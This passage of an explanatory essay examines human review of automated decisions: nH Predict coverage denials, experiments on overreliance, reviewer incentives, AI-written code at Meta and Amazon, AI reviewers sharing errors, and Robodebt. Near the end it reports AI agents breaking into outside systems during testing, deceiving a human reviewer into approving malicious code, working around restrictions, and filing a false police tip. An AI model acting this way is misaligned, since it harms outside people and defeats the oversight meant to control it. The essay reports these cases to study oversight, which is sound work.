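Reviewers with enough time to read a file may still lack the authority to act on it. naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages care for patients who leave hospital for a nursing home. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of people in a database of 6 million, and estimates how long the patient will need to stay. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the algorithm for STAT, a health news site, in articles reprinted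 on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

One of their cases was an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. She still could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

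UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, said the company doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions, which depend on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. But according to the Online Journalism Awards site's summary of STAT's series, naviHealth aimed to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days overall, and pressed employees to follow the predictions or risk losing their jobs.

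A target for the average leaves only a little room for individual patients to differ from their predictions. Suppose an employee looks after 50 patients with an average predicted stay of 16 days. A 1 per cent margin on the total of 800 days is eight days. If one patient needs three weeks more than predicted, the employee can meet the target only if others leave earlier than predicted. The employee could therefore know that a prediction was wrong and still have a strong reason to follow it.

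KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* reports that naviHealth staff treated the prediction as a first guess and added their own judgement until UnitedHealth bought the company, and that their new bosses then told them they were not really making the decisions. The change may have been less clear-cut, since the woman with the shattered shoulder was in her nursing home in 2019, before the purchase, and had a different insurer that used naviHealth.

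Many accounts report a 90 per cent error rate for nH Predict. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces this figure to a lawsuit alleging that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

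The families suing UnitedHealth argue that it broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. The judge let their contract claims continue and dismissed several others. A magistrate judge's *Order* (2026) in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota requires the company to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about these patients' care. The company must also produce its internal AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict, but not the source code. The order does not decide whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue as a class, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

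### Attention when the system is usually right

Reviewers with enough time and authority may still accept wrong answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as behavior, such as accepting an incorrect output, and distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude. A reviewer who distrusts a system but approves everything to get home on time is therefore overrelying on it.

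Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested whether a more accurate system makes people less careful. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes how he asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 99, 85 or 75 per cent of the time, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI made better assessments than those with the 85 per cent AI. They spent longer on each application and learned where the AI was weak, while recruiters with better AI worked faster and relied on it more.

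The experiment is good evidence that an organisation estimating the accuracy of a reviewed system cannot assume that reviewers will catch the same share of errors when the system improves. Dell'Acqua himself points out that this doesn't mean employers should buy worse systems. The recruiters also knew how good their AI was, which reviewers in a real office often do not.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School, describe a stronger effect in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They ran three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points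 less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

This may be sensible for an ordinary user. If a person gains 25 points when the assistant is right and loses 15 when it is wrong, the assistant improves their results as long as it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, and current models do far better than that on most such puzzles. A reviewer's job is different because a review is useful only when the system is wrong.

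Other experiments have found no general tendency to defer to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands advice about which teachers' contracts to renew, and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the three studies. In the second study, with 904 members of the public, participants followed advice from either source more often when it matched ethnic stereotypes.

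The third study, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this selective pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which broke shortly before the study, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. The studies also compared an algorithm with a human adviser, so they cannot rule out that people accept too much advice from both.

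Reviewers can also trust a system too little. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), the economist Alex Moehring discusses two experiments he ran with colleagues. In one, fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that was 95 per cent sure a statement was true, and they did worse than the AI would have done alone on cases where it was very confident. In the other, an AI read chest X-rays more accurately than about three-quarters of the more than 225 radiologists, yet access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. Access made them more accurate when the AI was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain.

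These people gave too much weight to their own judgement or too little to the AI's, so their mistakes were often cases where they overrode the AI when it was right. A manager who assumes that all reviewers are complacent may choose the wrong remedy. Both experiments used tools that gave a probability, and a language model's fluent explanation may affect people differently.

### Why effort falls as errors become rare

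Even a reviewer who can stay alert may have little reason to. Suppose that reading a case carefully, instead of approving it unread, costs a reviewer effort worth *k* to her. As before, *e* is the system's error rate and *c* is her catch rate when she reads carefully. Let *b* be what she personally gains from catching an error, including any bonus, praise or blame avoided. If she considers only her own interests, she will read carefully when

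e·c·b > k

This resembles the break-even rule, with the reviewer's gain in place of the loss from an error. As the system improves, the error rate *e* falls and so does her expected gain, but reading each case takes the same effort. Suppose she values that effort at $1 per case and catches 60 per cent of errors when she tries. At an error rate of 3 per cent, she must gain at least $56 from each catch for the effort to be worthwhile. At 0.5 per cent she needs $333, and at 0.1 per cent $1,667.

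An employer could pay her a bonus of that size for each catch. The bonuses would average about $1 per case at any error rate, because each bonus would grow as catches became rarer. If each uncaught error costs $800, as in the invented agency, the bonuses would cost more than they save at error rates below about 0.2 per cent. Large bonuses would also tempt reviewers to reject correct decisions, so someone would have to check the catches.

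Most employers rely on the fear of losing a job instead. Suppose a reviewer's job is worth $20,000 more to her than the alternative, and her employer traces one in ten missed errors to the reviewer responsible and dismisses her. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, reading a case carefully saves her an expected $1.20, just enough to justify the effort. At 0.05 per cent, it saves her only 60 cents. To keep her reading carefully, the employer would have to make the job worth over $33,000 more than the alternative, and pay the extra to every reviewer, including those who never see an error.

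Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. An organisation may then rationally go without a reviewer and accept occasional failures, delay using better AI, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans had reached a related result in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, an employer who needs a person to make an effort has more reason to let that person make the final decision, and may invest less in making the AI reliable.

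Reviewers can put in less effort without making decisions worse overall if the system has improved enough. If a system gets 3 per cent of cases wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, 1.2 per cent of all decisions go out wrong. If a better system gets 1 per cent wrong and the reviewers stop reading altogether, that figure still falls to 1 per cent. But if the new system gets 2 per cent wrong and reviewers catch only 20 per cent of the errors, it rises to 1.6 per cent, even though the system is more accurate than the old one. A manager who assumed that reviewers still caught 60 per cent would expect only 0.8 per cent.

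Real reviewers also care about other people, which the model leaves out. Some naviHealth employees objected to cutting off patients' care even though they had nothing to gain by objecting. Professional conscience can make up for weak incentives, but an employer who punishes people for acting on their conscience will probably see them do so less often.

### Near misses, lost skill and silence

Reviewers can also learn from experience to be careless. Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 cases unread, the system gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong, and 5 per cent of the people affected complain. She will have passed about five errors, but there is a 78 per cent chance that nobody complains and she sees no harm from skipping the work. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence justifies.

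People often treat a near miss, where something goes wrong but luck prevents the harm, as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, including NASA staff, to judge a manager who had skipped an investigation into a possible design flaw in a spacecraft. In one version the mission went smoothly, in another the flaw caused trouble but the craft survived by luck, and in a third the mission failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and well above the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decision. In a related experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to drive a simulated Mars rover through a dangerous storm.

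An error that a reviewer catches at the last moment is also a near miss. A manager can take the catch as proof that the controls work, and may well be right. But it also shows that the system would have harmed someone without the reviewer, which matters more if the manager is thinking of cutting the review.

Over several years, an organisation can come to accept warning signs that would once have alarmed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster, which killed all seven crew members. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they and their managers treated the damage as an acceptable risk, and they came to tolerate more of it. Vaughan found that people mostly followed the rules, so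 looking for rule-breakers would not have revealed the problem. An office that gradually lets its reviewers spend less time on each case can weaken its review in much the same way, without anyone deciding to abandon it.

Reviewers who rely on a system for long enough may also lose the skill to check it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent in the few months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so different patients or a heavier workload might explain some of the fall.

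Reviewers who notice errors may stop reporting them if nothing changes. The Meta employee who tried to raise a moderation problem found that the teams responsible no longer existed, and some naviHealth staff took their concerns to reporters. When objections are rare, it is hard for a leader to tell whether the system makes few errors or the staff has given up complaining. Tracking how often reviewers overrule the system, and what then happens to the reviewer and the case, would help distinguish the two.

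### Remedies that researchers have tested

A manager can add known errors to a reviewer's work and see how many the reviewer finds. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed why the added errors might help in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers in their experiment missed the object they were looking for 7 per cent of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30 per cent of the time when only 1 per cent did.

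Wolfe's group later reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) that several remedies did little good. One that worked was giving volunteers short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback, which kept them more alert when targets became rare again. However, the volunteers had missed rare targets mainly because they had become less willing to answer yes, and a remedy that makes them more willing will usually also produce more false alarms. In an office, those false alarms would be correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn.

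Planted errors also solve part of the incentive problem. If an employer plants errors in 2 per cent of cases, a bonus of about $83 for each one found is enough to justify $1 of effort per case, however rare the real errors are. The employer knows the right answers, so reviewers gain nothing by inventing errors. The employer can also measure the catch rate. If reviewers find 120 of 200 planted errors, they catch about 60 per cent of errors of that kind, give or take seven points. But an employer can't plant kinds of errors that nobody has thought of, and someone must remove every planted error before it affects a real person.

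Another remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested this and two other ways of slowing people down. In the study, 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Taken together, the three methods reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People tended to dislike the methods that worked best, so reviewers under time pressure would probably look for ways around them.

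Deciding first has another disadvantage. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first makes reviewers more independent, which is useful if they are good at the task but harmful if the AI is much better. The sample was very small.

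Paying people for correct answers and telling them their results can also help. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, doing both improved performance, but a wrong AI answer still made people less accurate. This result may be the best evidence against relying on bonuses alone, because the participants quickly learned whether they were right, while a claims reviewer may never find out.

Bastani and Cachon's work suggests choosing or designing systems whose weak points are predictable, so reviewers can concentrate on the cases the system is most likely to get wrong. A system that is 97 per cent accurate on every kind of case is harder to oversee than one that is nearly perfect on ordinary claims but often wrong about foreign pensions. This advice comes from a theoretical analysis and depends on someone knowing where the weak points are.

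These remedies would do little to help a doctor with ten seconds per claim or an employee whose job depends on matching a prediction. Cigna would need to give its doctors more time and the patient's records, and naviHealth would need to stop judging its staff by how closely they followed the algorithm. Both changes would cost money, and an insurer that adopted the system to save money has little reason to make them unless someone outside the company requires it.

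## AI-written work and AI reviewers inside technology companies

At most software companies, a programmer's change to the code goes live only after a colleague has read and approved it. This worked well enough while people wrote all the code, because a change usually takes a person much longer to write than to read. AI has made writing code much faster, so some companies now have far more code to review but no additional reviewers.

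### Three times the code and the same reviewers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's programmers write 100 changes a week and its reviewers have 50 hours to read them, or 30 minutes per change. AI then raises output to 300 changes a week. If reviewers still spend 30 minutes on each change, the backlog grows by 200 changes a week, and after ten weeks it amounts to 20 weeks' work. To avoid a backlog, reviewers must cut their time to ten minutes per change, or the company must let 200 changes a week go live unread.

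A queue at least keeps faulty code away from users, but product managers are unlikely to tolerate it for long. Suppose the company instead releases the extra changes without review. Before AI, 4 per cent of changes contained a serious fault, which came to four a week. Reviewers caught 60 per cent of those, so 1.6 went live. The AI writes better code, with faults in only 2 per cent of changes, but the higher volume means six faulty changes a week. Reviewers see two of them and catch 1.2, so 4.8 go live. The share of live changes with a fault is still 1.6 per cent, so a manager who tracks that share will see no deterioration, although users now encounter three times as many faults.

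That may be acceptable in return for three times the output. The tradeoff is worse for a large shopping site, where one bad change can stop every customer from paying. The company could have reviewers read every change to the payment system and let changes to the help pages go out without review.

The music service Spotify faced this problem in practice. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the company responded by reviewing its quality controls and changing its testing, its monitoring of live software and its ability to roll back, or undo, a release. Monitoring and rollback deal with faults after they reach users, which is tolerable for minor faults such as a broken playlist.

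The same shortage of attention can arise within a single task. An AI agent may make a plan, call on other software and revise the plan several times before its user has read the first step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe research in which experienced developers coped by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and by assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Theirs is a position paper and reports no new experiment. They want developers to build pauses into agents at important moments, and employers to rotate the people who oversee them. Both changes would slow the work, so a company that measures itself by output has a reason to avoid them.

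### Meta's Project OT

In January 2026, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that output per engineer had risen 30 per cent since the start of 2025, largely because of AI coding agents. The heaviest users' output had risen 80 per cent in a year, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). That month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his senior executives met at his compound in Hawaii and planned Project OT (Organization Transformation), which would give AI much of the staff's daily work.

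*Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Katie Paul, Reuters, August 2026) describes a plan for smaller groups of Meta employees to oversee AI agents doing work then done by thousands of people. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60 per cent, through layoffs, unfilled vacancies and the removal of people they considered poor performers. The cuts would come in May and November.

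The new teams would have had little time to check work. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, says Meta wanted teams of three to five people to do work that had taken 10 to 20. In a team of three, each change has at most two possible reviewers who know the project, and both are busy supervising agents of their own. He also argues that a team needs at least six engineers to take turns responding to failures at all hours. By June at least 11 Meta units had adopted small teams, or "pods", according to TechSpot. Under a related scheme, one senior leader would oversee 30 to 50 employees, while pod leads ran the daily work without a manager's formal authority.

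Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote that code changes to the company's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220 per cent in a year, but new or improved features reaching users had risen only 36 per cent. According to other internal posts, major technical and security incidents had risen 40 per cent, and the time spent responding to them 70 per cent. In March, infrastructure teams had warned of reliability problems. One complaint, posted in April, was that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute."

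On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave of layoffs. Meta went ahead with the first wave the next day and cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, notes that Reuters could not establish why he changed his mind. The disappointing figures may have been the reason, but employees were also in open revolt by then, and some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its spending on AI.

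Paul and Rozen report in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* that Zuckerberg told staff in July that agents had not progressed as quickly as he had expected, and that executives had misjudged the timing of the reorganisation. Few chief executives admit overconfidence so plainly, but his mistake concerned how fast the technology would improve and does not show that he overrated the accuracy of the agents Meta already had. He still expected larger benefits within three to six months.

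Meta has acknowledged Project OT, which it described as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority work. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* reports that Meta said the deeper cuts were only scenarios it had considered. Meta declined to comment on the incident figures.

### Did AI cause Meta's incidents?

Incidents rose much less than code changes did. If the figures cover the same systems, incidents per change fell by about 56 per cent, while incidents per new feature rose by about 3 per cent. The fall per change could mean that Meta's code became safer, but the number of changes per new feature more than doubled, so the agents may have split the same work into smaller pieces, each less likely to break anything. These ratios are uncertain because the count of code changes covered platforms and infrastructure, while the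 incidents may have come from anywhere in the company.

The time spent on each incident rose by about 21 per cent. AI-written faults may be harder to trace, or the people who could have traced them may have left their teams. At around the time of the layoffs, Meta also moved 20 to 30 per cent of the engineers in its infrastructure and product teams to work on AI training. Gergely spoke to teams that had lost engineers with critical knowledge this way. Losing that many engineers could cause more and longer incidents even if people had written all the code.

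The warnings of March and April came before the May layoffs, which is some evidence that the agents were part of the cause. Meta could find out more by comparing the incidents it traced to AI-written changes with those from other changes, in teams that had kept their staff. It has not published this comparison, and a before-and-after figure from one turbulent year cannot replace it.

### Amazon's outages

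On 5 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed for about six hours, and customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC, describes it as one of four serious incidents in a week. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives the reported losses as 6.3 million orders that day and 120,000 in an outage three days earlier.

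The Financial Times saw two versions of a document Amazon staff prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied publicly that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake do more damage than they should have.

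These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change even if he typed every line himself. Amazon's denial also covers about a week of incidents, while the deleted reference covered several months. Outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion corrected an error or spared the company embarrassment.

Reports also differ on whether Amazon brought back human checks. Some said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denies this and says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. However, Canadian Occupational Safety, citing internal documents that several outlets had reported, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers on those systems had to get additional approvals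 and document their changes more fully. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, had told staff that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon most likely tightened review of its critical systems for a time, without singling out engineers who used AI. That is sensible, because a fault in the checkout is very expensive whoever wrote the code.

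Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is a clearer example of a company adding a check. After an earlier outage in Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, AWS said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack noted that AWS did not say who counts as a peer. A senior employee had told the Financial Times that engineers let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that the resulting outages were small but "entirely foreseeable". AWS denied that the agent was to blame and that a second outage had affected AWS. Even so, it evidently thought that employees should no longer be able to access live systems without a colleague's review.

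Amazon has since changed how it describes a software engineer's job. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) explains that the revised guideline puts the outcome above the choice of tools. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes it as emphasising results for customers over how much AI engineers use. Engineers who are judged by their use of AI have a reason to accept its suggestions even when they have doubts, so the change may also help with review.

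### AI reviewers and shared errors

A company with too much code for its staff to read can have another AI system read it. In the earlier example, an AI reviewer could check all 300 of the week's changes, at any hour and without fatigue, which is very likely better than letting 200 of them through unread. The risk is that managers expect too much of the AI reviewer and remove the people who were catching the errors it misses.

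The share of work that goes out wrong is

*e* × *m*

where *e* is the writer's error rate and *m* is the share of *the writer's* errors that the reviewer misses. It is tempting to take *m* from the reviewer's score on some general test of finding faults. This is safe only if the two systems' errors are independent, meaning that the mistakes the writer makes are no harder than average for the reviewer to spot. If both systems learned from similar data, they may have picked up the same misconceptions, and then *m* will be higher than the test suggests.

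Suppose an AI writer makes 10,000 changes and gets 2 per cent of them, or 200, wrong. The AI reviewer missed 10 per cent of faults in a general test, so if the two systems' errors are independent, it misses 20 of the 200. Now suppose that 50 of the 200 faults come from a misconception the two systems share, and that the reviewer misses 90 per cent of those. It then misses 45 of the 50 and, at the 10 per cent rate, 15 of the other 150, or 60 in all. Its actual miss rate on this writer's work is 30 per cent, three times its rate in the test.

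The company might then add a second reviewer, either another AI of the same kind, which misses the same 45 shared errors, or a person who catches 60 per cent of errors of every type.

| Faults remaining | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 200 | 200 |
| After one AI reviewer | 20 | 60 |
| After a second AI of the same kind | 2 | about 47 |
| After a person instead of the second AI | 8 | 24 |

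If the two AIs make independent errors, the second AI is the better reviewer, because it catches 90 per cent of the remaining errors and the person catches only 60 per cent. But if the AIs share a misconception, the person is much more useful despite the lower catch rate, and a manager who compared only the catch rates would dismiss the wrong reviewer.

Amazon's wiki shows how AI tools can share an error. If a second tool had checked the first one's advice against the company's internal documentation, it would have found the same outdated page and confirmed the advice. Buying the second tool from a different developer would not have helped, because the error was in the documentation itself.

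People can also share a system's errors, as Michigan's fraud investigators did with MiDAS, so a human reviewer is not automatically independent. The person in the table is useful because her mistakes have different causes from the software's, and a company has to test whether that is so. It can ask experts to recheck a random sample of the changes that the AI reviewer passed and look for faults of the same type.

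Companies can also make reviewers less alike by using a different method of checking. Amazon's *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) presents one that combines AI with automated reasoning to find rare bugs that AI models miss in open-source software. Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic to work out what a program can do, so it should not share a language model's tendencies. It can still pass a program that meets its specification when the specification is wrong. Brooker is a vice-president at Amazon, which sells cloud and AI services, so he has an interest in the technique's success.

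Some evidence suggests that managers outside the software industry have begun to rely on AI to check AI. In a survey of British business leaders by the research firm GWI, 81 per cent used AI as an everyday tool, and some used one system to check another's facts. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that 56 per cent had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading. About a quarter reported financial losses as a result, and 35 per cent reported customer complaints.

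As in Workiva's survey, respondents could answer yes on the basis of a single bad case, and leaders also made bad decisions before they had AI. A more useful finding is that 84 per cent said they had seen at least one harmful consequence of inaccurate AI output in their business, so most of them cannot be relying on AI because they think it infallible. They may instead think that two systems are unlikely to make the same mistake. Leaders who think this are overconfident about using one system to check another, even if they are realistic about how often each system makes mistakes.

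### Incidents at the companies that build AI

The companies that develop the most advanced models know them better than any customer does and employ specialists to test them, but their agents have still surprised them. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models had gone beyond their instructions and broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by its testing contractor, Irregular, that accidentally gave the model internet access.

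The UK government's AI Security Institute reported similar behaviour by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own tests. In one case an agent used deception to pressure a human reviewer to approve malicious code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do. OpenAI rightly stressed that these conditions did not reflect ordinary use, so the incidents cannot provide an error rate for the products that customers buy. They are better evidence about the testers, who had not expected the agents to act against real people and organisations.

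In October Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

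In one of these actions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the city's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

A delay of that length matters more for agents than for people because agents do so many more tasks. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks and the company runs 5,000 tasks a day (these numbers are invented). If nobody notices for 60 days, the agent will have taken about 30 harmful actions. The British institute said it contained its own incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, which is quick, but that hour doesn't include the time before discovery. A company deciding how much human checking its agents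 need should know both how long problems go unnoticed and how long they take to contain.

Anthropic's incidents are the best documented, partly because it looked for them and published the results. OpenAI disclosed its July incident before the others did, and also featured in the British tests. Less evidence is available about Google DeepMind. Its agents may have behaved better, or it may have searched less thoroughly or published less. Ranking the companies by known incidents would therefore penalise those that report them.

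### How developers assess themselves

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, concluded in a November review that the report had understated the acceleration. In a separate assessment that month, with access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

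Anthropic had underrated what its models were contributing, which is a different mistake from overrating a model's accuracy and in one respect the opposite. It could still lead to weak oversight. If managers expect the next large jump in ability in a year and it comes in six months, they will be late in preparing the reviewers and monitoring tools that the new models require. Outsiders have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

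Anthropic has been more cautious about some of its automated checks. Its interpretability team tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, and can now translate some of that activity into text. The company already runs monitors based on such tools, but in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

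Monitors that read a model's internal activity may still be valuable as a second check. They could detect a problem that leaves no trace in the model's answers, which a human or AI reviewer who reads only the answers would miss. How much a monitor adds depends on how often it catches what the other checks miss, and a company can measure that only while the other checks are still running.

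## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a simple calculation to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money. The scheme, known as Robodebt, was meant to recover welfare overpayments. Its software was far cruder than the AI agents at Meta or Amazon, but outsiders know much more about what its leaders believed. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses. It reported in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview.

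The Department of Human Services, since renamed Services Australia, ran the benefits office Centrelink and designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law.

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly tells Centrelink that she has no income in those fortnights. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. *Income averaging* divides this total by 26 and attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

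As an example with invented rules, say the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to only A$200, so the software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. Robodebt also charged a 10 per cent penalty, which brings her apparent debt to A$5,720, although she owes nothing.

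The mistake in this example is to treat an annual total as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, when Australian law requires Centrelink to use fortnightly earnings. The tax office's figure and the arithmetic are both correct. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but they are less likely to need benefits for part of it. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A test on ordinary full-time employees would therefore have made averaging look much more accurate than it was for the people Centrelink dealt with.

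### The check that disappeared

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but it treated a discrepancy only as a reason for an officer to investigate.

| Step | Before 2015 | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the likeliest overpayments | 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with more years added later |
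| First contact | An officer read the file and contacted the recipient | A letter told the recipient to explain the discrepancy online |
| Finding pay records | The officer could require the employer to supply them | The recipient had to find them |
| If the recipient sent nothing | The officer asked the employer | The software averaged the income and raised a debt |

Before Robodebt, officers sometimes used averaging, but usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Robodebt applied it automatically when recipients did not respond. This approval by default was harsh because a debt went ahead unless the person accused of owing it managed to stop it.

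Many people could not provide the income details the letters asked for. The letters covered income from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. Human Services left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people reply online. Some people who replied confirmed that their annual income was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it and send them a bill.

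The planned number of reviews was about 14 times the old number. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year. The new cases were also weaker, because officers had already examined the most promising files from each year. The Commission concluded in its overview that those files had probably yielded most of the money. The budget nevertheless assumed gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the first three years of discrepancies, or about A$1,270 per review.

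Keeping people involved would not alone have prevented the false debts. In 2015 Human Services ran a version of the scheme with staff instead of software, but the staff also relied on the tax data when a recipient did not reply. The valuable part of the old review was asking the employer for pay records. Without those records, an officer was in much the same position as the fraud investigators in Michigan who accepted wages averaged over a quarter.

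### What officials knew before the launch

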